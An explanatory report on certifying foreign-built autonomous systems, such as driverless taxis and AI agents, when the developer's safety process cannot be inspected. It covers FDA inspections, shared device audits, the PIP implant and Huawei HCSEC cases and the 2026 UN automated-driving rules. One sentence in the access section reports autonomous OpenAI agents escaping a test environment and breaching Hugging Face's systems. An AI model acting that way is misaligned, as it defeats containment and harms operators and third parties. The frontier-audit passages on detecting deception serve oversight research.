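# Certifying foreign-built autonomous systems when the developer's safety process cannot be inspected

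## What a certifier must establish and why the developer's process may be closed

Certification is a formal statement, by a public authority or a body it appoints, that a product meets stated requirements. Lifts and children's car seats need it, and increasingly so do autonomous systems, which are products whose software chooses its own actions, such as driverless taxis, programs that read X-rays and AI agents that operate computers. Many of these products cross borders, so the authority of the country where people will use the product (the host regulator) must decide whether to certify something that a developer designed, trained and tested abroad. The authority of the developer's own country (the home regulator) may have watched that work closely, or it may be that nobody did.

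A certifier must establish more than it can learn by examining the finished product. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, requires the manufacturer's documents to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk within its declared operating limits, meaning no more risk than a human-driven vehicle in a comparable service. The documents must also show that the vehicle meets the performance requirements and that the manufacturer developed it by the method it declared. An authority can check much of the performance on a test track, but it cannot check the development method there, because development took place before the vehicle reached the border.

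### The basic terms

Under type approval, an authority certifies a product type before anyone sells it. A new hatchback sold in France, for example, falls under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018). The approval authority certifies the type, and the manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each car it builds to that type.

Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares compliance itself and the authority checks afterwards, as with a pickup truck sold in the United States. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA (2020), has restated that its published test procedures govern its own compliance tests, and that manufacturers need not design vehicles so that those tests can run on them. The agency checks compliance later by randomly testing new vehicles, as its *OVSC Mission* describes. A host regulator abroad may therefore have no home approval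 to accept for an American-built car.

Recognition means accepting another authority's approval as valid without making a new decision, as a car-hire desk does with a foreign driving licence. Reliance is weaker, because the host regulator uses another authority's assessment as evidence but still decides for itself. The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) from IMDRF, the forum of the world's medical device regulators, gives Australia and the United Kingdom as an example of recognition and Singapore as an example of reliance. Singapore's authority shortens its review of a device that a trusted regulator has already approved, but it asks for proof of that approval and a summary of the technical file, can demand more, and keeps the final decision. IMDRF classes recognition as one type of reliance, but the distinction matters because a regulator that makes its own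 decision remains answerable for it.

A process audit examines how a developer designs, trains, tests and manages a product, while a product test examines the product itself. In a vehicle or AI company, the auditor looks mainly at the safety management system, which is the set of procedures the developer uses to find, reduce and monitor risks.

BSI's *safety case* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific environment. For a driverless shuttle on a university campus, the safety case might set out the route, speed limit and daylight operating hours, identify the hazards that remain under those conditions, and cite the test results that address each hazard. The argument would need to be redone if the route changed.

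### Why learned systems need process evidence

An authority can learn a lot about a brake or a valve without meeting the engineers. The specification states what the part must do, a laboratory can load it until it fails, and the next unit off the same line will behave much like the last. Developers of learned systems, however, set the system's parameters by training it on examples, so no line of code states what the vehicle will do when a child runs out from behind a van. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* notes that older vehicle standards cover hardware and software failures and functional deficiencies, but fall short for highly automated driving that depends on machine learning. With AI agents, users also provide goals and tools and leave the agent to choose the strategy, which makes its behaviour harder to predict or verify, as the AI evaluation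 organisation Apollo Research (2026) observes.

Test results for a learned system are hard to interpret without knowing how it was trained. The EU regulation publishes its test scenarios. For instance, the vehicle must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h while the vehicle travels at up to 60 km/h. Publishing a brake test does little harm, because a brake that stops the car in the required distance can do so on any dry road. But a developer can train a learned system on the published scenarios, and a good score is then weak evidence of how the system will respond to a pedestrian who behaves differently. Language models can also pick up test questions by accident, because their training text may already contain the questions and answers. The score is the same whether the model worked out the answer or remembered it, and only someone who knows what went into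 training can tell these cases apart with confidence. An authority can reduce the problem by writing new tests and keeping them secret.

The product can also change after approval. A software update may alter how a vehicle brakes on every road at once. An AI system's behaviour can shift even when the underlying model stays the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists standing instructions, filters, tools and rules for routing requests among the possible causes. It calls the result configuration drift and warns that audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks. The EU regulation requires an identifier for the approved driving software, which lets an authority see that a relevant change has happened. Whether the change was safe depends on how the developer tests updates before release, which is part of its safety process.

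The European Commission says it requires a safety management system and the manufacturer's own validation results because automated driving systems are too complex for performance tests alone. The draft UN regulation on automated driving systems goes further. Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told the UN vehicle forum in March 2026 that the text relies more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring (collecting safety data once the product is in use) than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The draft is not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on 30 July, and they can still block it if more than one-fifth of them object within six months.

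Process evidence is still not sufficient, because a company can keep immaculate records and build a system that drives badly. The EU regulation therefore requires the authority to verify, through spot checks and tests, that the manufacturer follows its documented processes and that the vehicle behaves as documented.

### Levels of access

How much of this a host regulator can establish depends on what it can see. Research on AI audits distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and observe outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's inner workings, including its weights, the numbers set during training. Grey-box access lies between the two, and its definition varies by author. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers the code,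 data, documentation and internal test findings behind the product. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead counts training data as part of white-box access, and describes the typical black-box investigator as an external regulator called in after an incident.

The distinction Casper and colleagues make is more useful to a host regulator. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as those that several Chinese developers publish, and inspect every parameter without learning how the developer trained or tested it. The table follows the order in which a foreign authority usually encounters the evidence.

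| What the regulator can see | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | The developer has committed itself to a stated use and stated limits | The developer keeps to them |
| Black-box use | The system responded safely in the situations tried | No untried situation produces a dangerous response |
| The physical product or model weights | The copy tested matches the copy on sale | The test questions were absent from the training data |
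| Confidential documents | The developer identified a given hazard and planned a test for it | Staff ran that test as written |
| Staff interviews and site audit | Staff followed the release procedure in the cases sampled | No project outside the sample bypassed it |
| Training data and code | Particular test items do not appear in the data supplied | The trained system will behave safely in new situations |

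The lower rows do not replace the upper ones. An auditor with the complete training data still has to drive the car.

The EU's driverless vehicle regulation, as adopted in 2022, divides the confidential material into three parts. The manufacturer submits a brief information document with its application, and this document becomes part of the approval. The manufacturer also gives the authority a fuller package covering the system's design, functions and safety concept, which the authority must keep available for at least ten years after production ends. The manufacturer keeps the most sensitive analysis, including the hazard analyses and the validation plans and results, but must open it to inspection, for example at its engineering site, so the authority can read it without holding a copy.

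For frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability, Brundage and colleagues match levels of access to the confidence each can support. Their lowest assurance level takes a few weeks and uses black-box access, some non-public information about the system and a few staff interviews. It can catch dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, but not deliberate concealment or a gap between the company's documents and its practice. The next level takes months and adds internal records, deeper access to the system and interviews across several departments. An auditor can then repeat some of the company's tests and notice if it published only the flattering ones, but would still miss sophisticated fraud. Two higher levels aim to detect deception, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged neither feasible yet.

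More access does not always improve an audit, though. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three audit tasks, varying how much of the model's internals the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make and how large a detection program the auditor could train. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the internals in estimating how differently a small classifier treated two groups. Access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who reported the model's answer to a different question. In detecting lies by four large language models, the first level of internal access helped most, and deeper access sometimes gave no improvement on kinds of lie the detection program had not been trained on.

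So a regulator who cannot get the weights may be able to negotiate for more queries instead, at least for some questions. The experiments are a limited guide, because two of the three used small classifiers that the researchers had built themselves, and all three compared only ways of examining the product. None measured what documents, interviews or a site visit would have added, and those are the sources of evidence about the developer's process.

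### Causes of closure

A host regulator that asks for the process and does not get it needs to know why, since the obstacles call for different responses.

A regulator's power to enter premises, take papers and question staff stops at the border, even among friendly governments. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power in the territory of another unless some rule permits it. A foreign inspector therefore needs the developer's consent to visit a laboratory, and often the home government's as well.

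A developer may keep its process closed to protect its own trade secrets, and its fear of losing them has some basis. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can use even ordinary query access to extract training data or to train a rival model on the answers, and Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen. Certifiers can address this concern by reading material on site, using monitored devices, and signing non-disclosure agreements with real penalties.

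Laws on data export and state secrets can restrict what a willing developer shares. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and a cautious developer may interpret this as covering a foreign regulator's request. EU privacy law restricts the export of personal data, which can include street video showing faces and number plates. In such cases, the regulator has to deal with the home government or settle for evidence that doesn't require exporting the protected data.

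Export controls can also prevent a certifier from inspecting the developer's process. Brundage and colleagues note that these controls can restrict which foreign nationals may see certain information. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. A reading room at the developer's office solves the trade-secret problem, but an inspector barred by export controls would still need a licence or have to send a colleague of a permitted nationality.

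Sometimes the developer refuses access or grants very little. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only external investigation was conducted by three researchers over six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could pursue seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company withholds access without adequate justification, a practice they take from financial auditing.

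The last obstacle is the regulator's own lack of capacity. An authority may have the legal right to read a training log but no staff who can understand it. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at their lowest level and $1 million or more at the next, which would strain the budget of a small country's vehicle or device agency. Shared audits, outside specialists or reliance on a better-staffed authority might help such an agency, but more legal power would not.

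These causes overlap, and a developer that doesn't want to disclose its process can claim that the law forbids disclosure. A regulator can test that claim by asking which legal provision applies, which documents it covers, and whether the developer has applied for permission to share them.

### Closed to everyone, or shown to one authority

It also matters whether a process closed to the host regulator has been open, in confidence, to someone else. One example is Tesla's confidential file behind the European approval of its driver assistance system. Outside auditors also inspect many medical device factories. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, as IMDRF describes it, an approved auditing organisation inspects a manufacturer once, and several countries' regulators use the result.

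If another assessor has already inspected the developer's process, the host regulator does not have to repeat the inspection. It can ask for the report, with the developer's consent if confidentiality requires it, question the people who wrote it, or seek a place on the next audit. It must then judge how competent and independent the assessor was, what it was allowed to see, and whether it examined the same software version for the same use. For example, an audit of a vehicle for driving on the right leaves many questions open about its use in Japan, where traffic drives on the left.

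Private assessors can fill a similar role. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. A regulator elsewhere can learn from the published findings, but it did not choose the questions and cannot see what the companies withheld. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and the public.

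If nobody outside the company has examined the process, the host regulator has no report to request and no assessor to question. It can still test the product, limit its use, and make inspection a condition of entry to its market.

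## Making inspection a condition of market entry

A regulator can bar a foreign factory's products from its market if the factory refuses inspection, even though it cannot force its way in. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects medical device makers around the world on this basis. Companies let its inspectors in because they want to sell to Americans. Vehicle authorities that audit foreign manufacturers rely on the same incentive.

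### An FDA device inspection, step by step

A foreign company that sells medical devices in the United States must register its sites with the FDA and name a US agent. The FDA uses the registrations to plan its inspections. US law requires it to schedule them by risk, so it should inspect a maker of heart valves with two recent recalls sooner than a maker of tongue depressors with none.

A 2017 law requires the FDA to announce device inspections in advance, at home and abroad, unless it is investigating a specific concern, according to the agency's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing a Drug or Device Inspection* (2024). Foreign sites have had up to 12 weeks' warning, according to the law firm Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). The agency will work around holidays, bad weather and security problems,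 but a company may be breaking the law if it refuses to agree on a date, or stops answering messages, without a reasonable explanation.

On arrival, the investigator shows credentials and hands over a written notice. The right to inspect covers the premises, equipment, materials and labelling, and for some products it extends to records, processes and controls. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has also been able to demand device records before a visit or instead of one. That power is especially useful for a program that reads X-rays, because such software is developed in an office and most of the evidence of how it was built is in documents. The FDA's examples of obstruction include leaving an investigator in a conference room without the necessary papers, or announcing on the agreed day that the plant has shut down. The agency accepts some delays, such as when a company requires protective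 clothing in a sterile area or needs time to translate records into English.

At the end of the visit, the investigator gives management a written list of any problems. The company can reply with corrections, and the FDA decides whether to close the matter, send a warning letter or stop imports. The FDA keeps a standing import alert, last updated in October 2026, for devices from firms that have not met its quality system requirements.

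If the company refuses the inspection, the FDA can act against the product without evidence that anything is wrong with it. Section 501(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act deems drugs and devices "adulterated", which makes them illegal to sell, if the owner, operator or agent of the site they come from delays, denies or limits an inspection, or refuses entry. Congress wrote the rule for drugs in 2012 and extended it to devices in 2017. Because the rule covers limiting an inspection, a company that admits inspectors but withholds records faces the same penalty as one that refuses them entry.

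FDA's *Import Alert 89-16* has a "Red List" of device firms that refused to let a foreign inspection start or finish. Border officials may detain every product from a listed firm without examining it. Under the alert, the refusal is grounds for concluding that the factory does not meet US quality rules. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw the same kind of adverse inference, which has legal force under the FDA alert.

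Detention works best on physical goods. Customs officers can hold a pallet of infusion pumps, but a software download doesn't pass through a port. Selling an adulterated program would still be illegal, but the FDA would probably have to enforce the ban against the American distributor or customer.

### Surprise inspections and the 2025 expansion

In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced inspections of foreign plants producing food, essential medicines and other medical products for Americans. *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025), a post on the legal blog Daily Intake, reports that the agency was making about 12,000 domestic inspections a year and 3,000 foreign ones in more than 90 countries. These totals cover everything the agency regulates, so only some of the inspections were for devices.

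The FDA said it found deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms often had weeks to prepare. The true difference between foreign and domestic factories could be smaller, since the agency may choose its foreign visits more selectively, or larger, since advance notice gives a factory time to tidy up.

The plan grew out of a pilot that began in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024 the FDA had made 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced, according to the certification body NSF in *US FDA* (2025). The pilot focused on drug factories, but Walsh, Petrikovsky and Claud (2025), lawyers who specialise in FDA matters, read the announcement as extending surprise visits to food and device makers. A surprise visit to a device factory still needs a specific cause, though, because the announcement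 cannot override the 2017 notice requirement, which is set by statute.

The FDA also needs enough inspectors. According to anonymous officials cited by Daily Intake, recent staff cuts had made it harder for the inspection teams to keep up. The agency promised clearer rules on when investigators must refuse hotel rooms and transport from the companies they inspect.

### Sharing one audit among several regulators

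Regulators can save resources by sharing inspections, as they do in the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP). The manufacturer chooses and pays an approved private firm to audit its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking its products. SGS, an auditing firm, describes the audit cycle in *MDSAP in a Nutshell* (2022) as a complete initial audit, surveillance audits in each of the next two years, and a re-audit in the third.

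The program is meant to share work among regulators "while respecting the sovereignty of each authority" (FDA, 2022), so each regulator decides for itself what to do with the report. The table draws on SGS's account and *FDA Audit Policy for Medical Devices*.

| Country | How its regulator uses the audit report |
|---|---|
| Australia | As part of the evidence for market authorisation, with some exceptions |
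| Brazil | To issue certificates of good manufacturing practice, and as input to its reviews before and after sale |
| Canada | As a mandatory requirement for every device class except the lowest-risk |
| Japan | To reduce its own work; it may replace a site visit with a remote audit |
| United States | In place of routine inspections, but not for specific concerns, compliance follow-ups or inspections tied to a product's approval |

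The EU takes part only as an observer. The FDA delegates routine inspections and conducts inspections itself when it has a particular reason to look. That seems a sensible division for any host regulator, because a private auditor who visits yearly and is paid by the company being audited is poorly placed to investigate fraud.

### Announced audits and the PIP implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards, and thousands of women received them. The German firm TÜV Rheinland audited PIP as its notified body, a private organisation that an EU government has authorised to assess devices. Both firms were in the EU, so no hostile government or export ban prevented the auditor from inspecting PIP.

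TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, according to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in case C-219/15. TÜV Rheinland never inspected the implants or PIP's business records. In 2010, the French authorities established that PIP was using industrial silicone. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not using the approved silicone.

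The court ruled in February 2017 that the EU directive then in force gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records. But it said that a notified body with evidence that a device may not comply must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The law firm Bristows says in its *Case analysis* that notified bodies otherwise have some discretion in how they work, provided they act with due diligence. The court left the question of when a negligent notified body must compensate patients to national law.

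This rule can fail because the evidence of fraud may be in records that the auditor has no general duty to open. If the evidence was in PIP's invoices, TÜV Rheinland needed to read them before it had any reason for suspicion.

EU policy had already begun to change by the time of the ruling. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced audits at least once every three years. Visa requirements can make it hard to surprise a foreign factory, so the Commission also recommended that, where auditors need a visa, the contract include an invitation with the dates left blank for them to fill in. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation then made unannounced audits compulsory, at least once every five years.

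### Fabricated data from test laboratories

Medical device makers often pay outside laboratories to run safety tests, including animal tests, and put the results in their applications to the FDA. In early 2024 the agency warned manufacturers that some of these results were fabricated or copied from other companies' submissions. Many of the suspect submissions contained results from laboratories in China or India, according to Medical Device Network. A surprise visit to the device maker's factory would not necessarily have caught this fraud, because it happened in the outside laboratories.

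In September 2024 the FDA sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link in Tianjin and a Soochow University institute in Suzhou known as SDWH. It cited poor oversight of laboratory work and violations in animal care, and said it was still reviewing applications that contained their data. By May 2025 the FDA had sent both laboratories further letters about the integrity of their data. It had determined that Mid-Link, in several instances, copied results from another study or created false or otherwise invalid data. According to the FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity*, the agency will reject all data from all studies at either facility until the laboratory fixes the problems.

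Device makers were affected too. The FDA had already said in its 2024 warning that such data left it unable to authorise some devices, according to RAPS (2025), the professional society for regulatory affairs. The law firm Alston & Bird points out in *Addressing Data Integrity Challenges in Medical Device Submissions* (2025) that the later rejection affected every applicant relying on Mid-Link's results. Some of those applicants may have done nothing wrong, and some of the rejected studies may have been sound, but a regulator cannot easily identify the genuine results from a laboratory that has invented others several times. The FDA now encourages applicants to use laboratories accredited under its own scheme, though applicants remain responsible for checking the data.

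The FDA receives applications from many companies, so it has a chance of noticing the same results in two of them. A smaller regulator that sees only one developer's file, or a summary of it, could easily miss the copying. The same risk applies to an AI developer's safety case if it relies on outside tests that the regulator cannot trace back to the original records.

### Huawei's source code in Banbury

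British inspectors had much deeper access to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. They could read its source code for years but could still give the government only limited assurance about its equipment.

Huawei opened its Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as intelligence officers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, oversaw HCSEC's technical work and approved its programme. From 2014, a board chaired by the head of the NCSC, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair, reported on HCSEC each year.

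The accountancy firm Ernst & Young checked annually that Huawei's headquarters did not control the centre, and found no major concerns. There were smaller problems. In 2019 Huawei was late with 5 of the 30 hardware deliveries and 3 of the 27 software deliveries that the centre requested, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). Three reports on low-impact flaws also reached Huawei before the centre formally disclosed them to the NCSC or the network operators. In 2020 a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, a freedom the board called vital in its *Annual Report 2021* (2021).

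The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations that year. The NCSC considered its analysts world-class. Yet the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*, published in July 2018, gave only limited assurance that Britain had sufficiently mitigated the national security risks from Huawei. The board repeated that judgement in 2019 and 2020.

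#### Matching the code to the network

One reason was that the centre could not show that the code it had inspected was the code running in British networks. The inspectors read the source code that programmers write, but operators install a binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from that code. The inspectors must therefore build their own binary from the source they have read, using the developer's tools and settings, and compare it with the installed version. If the two match, apart from differences the inspectors can explain, the board calls this binary equivalence.

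The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only a subset of the source code. Huawei promised in December 2016 to supply the full code, and by the end of 2017 it had redelivered every package. All the new packages contained more code than the old ones, so the inspectors' earlier reviews had covered incomplete code.

By the 2018 report, even with complete code, Huawei and the centre could repeatedly build only one of their four pilot products, a piece of broadband equipment, to match the released version. No British operator could deploy that version at the time, because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. The board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) traced the problem with matching builds to how Huawei built its software. Build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, some tools could produce different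 output from the same input, and components with apparently identical version numbers differed significantly. The NCSC had limited confidence that Huawei itself understood what was in any given build.

By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight product builds. The HCSEC Oversight Board welcomed the result but did not expect it to last, because Huawei was still producing matching builds as a special project rather than as a normal part of its releases. Huawei promised that from December 2020 it would provide matching builds for all official releases of its carrier products in Britain. An authority that wants to match an AI model to its training record faces a related problem.

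In 2019, four British operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre also had to analyse each operator's software separately. Huawei said the versions came from a global product line, but the board had no evidence of this. The centre therefore couldn't use security analysis from other countries, because that analysis might have covered different software.

#### What the inspectors learned from the code

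Binary equivalence shows which code is running, but not whether the code is any good. The inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018, and found repeated evidence that Huawei's developers ignored the company's own secure coding rules. The NCSC suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. After the centre found critical flaws in fixed-line broadband equipment in 2019, Huawei's fix added a command that could switch off protective checks. The NCSC put the defects down to poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them.

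Huawei's code gave the inspectors good evidence about a development process they could only partly observe, but no power to change it. British officials first demanded proper control of Huawei's code versions and build tools in 2010, and serious problems remained eight years later. Huawei announced a five-year, $2 billion programme to reform its software engineering, but the NCSC had not seen a credible plan for it by the 2020 report.

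The NCSC argued that finding these defects was a sign that the arrangement was working, and there is a good case for that view. Because the centre understood the installed equipment fairly well, the NCSC could tell Huawei what to repair, and the operators could guard against known weaknesses. The NCSC said that even limited assurance was possible only because of this understanding. It expected new products to be harder to manage, since nobody in Britain would yet know their defects.

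In May 2019 the United States restricted Huawei's access to American technology, and the company began replacing components. The centre expected the redesigned hardware to take more effort to examine. After the United States tightened the restrictions in 2020, the NCSC reassessed whether it could still manage the risk. It advised operators to stop buying certain products, partly because it feared that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance about them. In 2022 the government ordered 35 operators to remove Huawei technology from public 5G networks by the end of 2027 (*Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022).

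The board's last published report, from June 2021, found good progress on specific faults but no overall improvement in Huawei's software engineering during 2020. The next report was still unpublished nearly two years later, according to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*. The government has since ended the board's work and replaced it with what it calls "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

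## Approving a driverless vehicle under the 2026 UN rules

The Banbury centre inspected Huawei's products for one country's networks, whereas vehicle authorities are trying to let one of them inspect a developer's safety process on behalf of the others. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations is the UN body where national vehicle authorities agree common rules. In June 2026 it voted for two texts on automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) is a template that each country can write into its own law.

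Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the two texts share a technical foundation. Both cover any system that does all the driving within its limits, from a car whose driver may look away on the motorway to a taxi with no driver.

Suppose a company in Japan develops a driverless taxi and wants to sell it in Switzerland, and both countries apply No. 185. The company would seek approval from Japan's transport ministry, which would examine the taxi and how the company built it. The Swiss authority, as host regulator, would normally have to accept Japan's approval without examining the evidence itself.

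### The safety standard

The taxi must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The second requirement is stricter than matching the average human driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

The draft of GTR 26 sets no quantitative thresholds for either test, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It says that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the system should aim to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. The manufacturer has to propose its own way of measuring "competent and careful". According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, guidance wording from July 2026 would let the manufacturer either compare the system with a reference driver or define safe behaviour directly, with no preference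 between the two. The manufacturer would also have to account for national differences. For example, if the Japanese company took its reference driver's reaction times from Tokyo, it would need to explain why that driver is a fair standard for an icy road above Davos.

There is also some doubt about whether the taxi must protect animals. In May 2026 the group Sentient Futures proposed adding them to the definition of other road users. The UN experts noted that an annex already describes animal behaviour as specifically as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some questioned whether a car should have to respond to insects. The experts postponed the question to a later meeting, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

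Under the UN rules, the manufacturer argues that its system is safe, and the authority judges the argument. A fixed set of pass/fail tests would be easier to apply, and a host regulator could repeat them, but a city taxi and a lorry that drives itself on motorways face different dangers, so one list would fit neither well. Road mileage can't show that a system is safe before sale either, because deaths are so rare per mile that a test fleet would take impractically long to demonstrate a low rate. The drawback of relying on an argument is that two competent authorities can disagree about it. American vehicle standards must by law be specific and objective, Sidley notes, so the United States would have to rewrite much of the UN text before using it as a standard.

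### From audit to approval

The table sets out the main steps in examining the taxi. The last column lists what stays uncertain even if the authority does its work well.

| Step | What the manufacturer supplies | What the authority verifies | What the authority takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the safety management system | Procedures, responsibilities, training plans and audit records | The procedures exist, and staff followed them in the cases sampled | Staff followed them in the other cases |
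| Simulation credibility check | A description of the simulator, its limits and how it compares with physical tests | The simulator is accurate enough for the claims that depend on it | The company has disclosed the runs that went badly |
| Track and road tests | Test plans and results | The tests cover reasonably foreseeable conditions | The results of tests that no official watched |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence | The evidence supports the claims | The company has missed no serious hazard |
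| Confirmatory tests | A vehicle and technical help | The taxi behaves as described in the situations chosen | It behaves as well in other situations |
| In-service monitoring | Incident reports and performance data | The company investigates problems and corrects them | The company notices and reports every serious event |

The safety management system has to cover the taxi's whole life, from development to use on the road, and independent auditors from inside and outside the company must review it periodically. The authority, or a testing body it appoints, begins by checking the written safety policy, including whether it recognises the risks of the work and sets out who is responsible for safety.

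Some of the edits proposed in July 2026 would make this audit easier to pass. One would replace the expectation that the company actively develop its staff's competence through structured training with a check that training plans exist. Another would drop the word "effective" from a description of the company's communication channels, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance can't change the duties in the regulation, but an inspector who followed such wording exactly could pass a company that has a good training plan and badly trained engineers.

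Simulation lets the company try thousands of variations on a rare event, such as a child stepping out between parked vans in sleet. The results are useless unless the simulated sleet blinds the sensors as real sleet would. One way to check the simulator is to run the same manoeuvre in it and on a track, then compare the results. The UK and the European Commission have proposed a similar approach to virtual testing in other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a workshop on the idea left several issues open, including what qualifications the authorities need and how much safety margin to allow for the simulator's errors.

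Engineers can stage a near-collision with a dummy pedestrian on a track, and tests on public roads expose the vehicle to situations nobody planned. The authority doesn't need to watch every test. Inside Global Tech describes regulators auditing the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check whether it covers the situations the vehicle could reasonably be expected to encounter.

The safety case brings all this evidence together. The Japanese company might claim that the taxi gives way to pedestrians at unlit crossings. It would support the claim with simulator runs, track tests at night and sensor data, and explain why these are enough for the streets where the taxi will operate. A good assessor looks for missing evidence, such as a test with a pedestrian in dark clothing.

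That kind of questioning is harder with an "end-to-end" system, in which one AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to steer. If a system has separate parts, an engineer can ask whether it failed to detect a pedestrian or detected her but responded wrongly. With an end-to-end system, there may be no clear answer. Japan told the UN drafting group in October 2026 that such systems raise concerns about limited visibility into their decisions, reproducing their behaviour and finding the causes of accidents. It proposed that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

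After reading the safety case, the authority runs its own confirmatory tests, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) lists as part of the compliance assessment. These tests can reveal that the safety case is wrong, though a few dozen runs can't establish that the taxi is safe.

Regulation No. 185 doesn't always specify how the authority should check a requirement. In a September 2026 paper, the UK identified requirements with no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. One authority could thoroughly test a requirement that has no assessment provision while another accepts the manufacturer's claim to meet it, and both would issue the same approval.

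#### Monitoring and updates after approval

Once the taxi is carrying passengers, the company must monitor its performance, investigate safety problems and report serious ones. The taxi must also record safety-related data, which the authority can use to check the company's account of a crash. Under draft guidance, investigators should be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard, without relying on the manufacturer's private tools.

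Honest reporting still matters. In San Francisco in 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by the American company Cruise. The taxi hit her and then dragged her along the road. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to the federal regulator, and later admitted filing a false report. That crash had witnesses, but a near miss on an empty street may leave no trace outside the company's own logs.

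Near misses could nevertheless give an authority earlier warning than crashes. In October 2026, the European Commission presented the drafting group with research using driving data that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The research tested how well simple measures distinguish crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time remaining before a collision scored 0.832. The data came from human drivers, so the measures could work less well for an automated system that makes different mistakes.

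Updates also create a difficulty, because the company may retrain its driving model several times a year. The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system", an audited set of procedures covering training data, model development, testing and changes. A stated advantage is that authorities would not need to re-approve model updates. The system would give regulators a better view of how a company trains its models, which the current vehicle rules address only indirectly. It would also make them more dependent on the audit, because a badly retrained model could reach the road without another check by the authority.

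### Recognition under the 1958 Agreement

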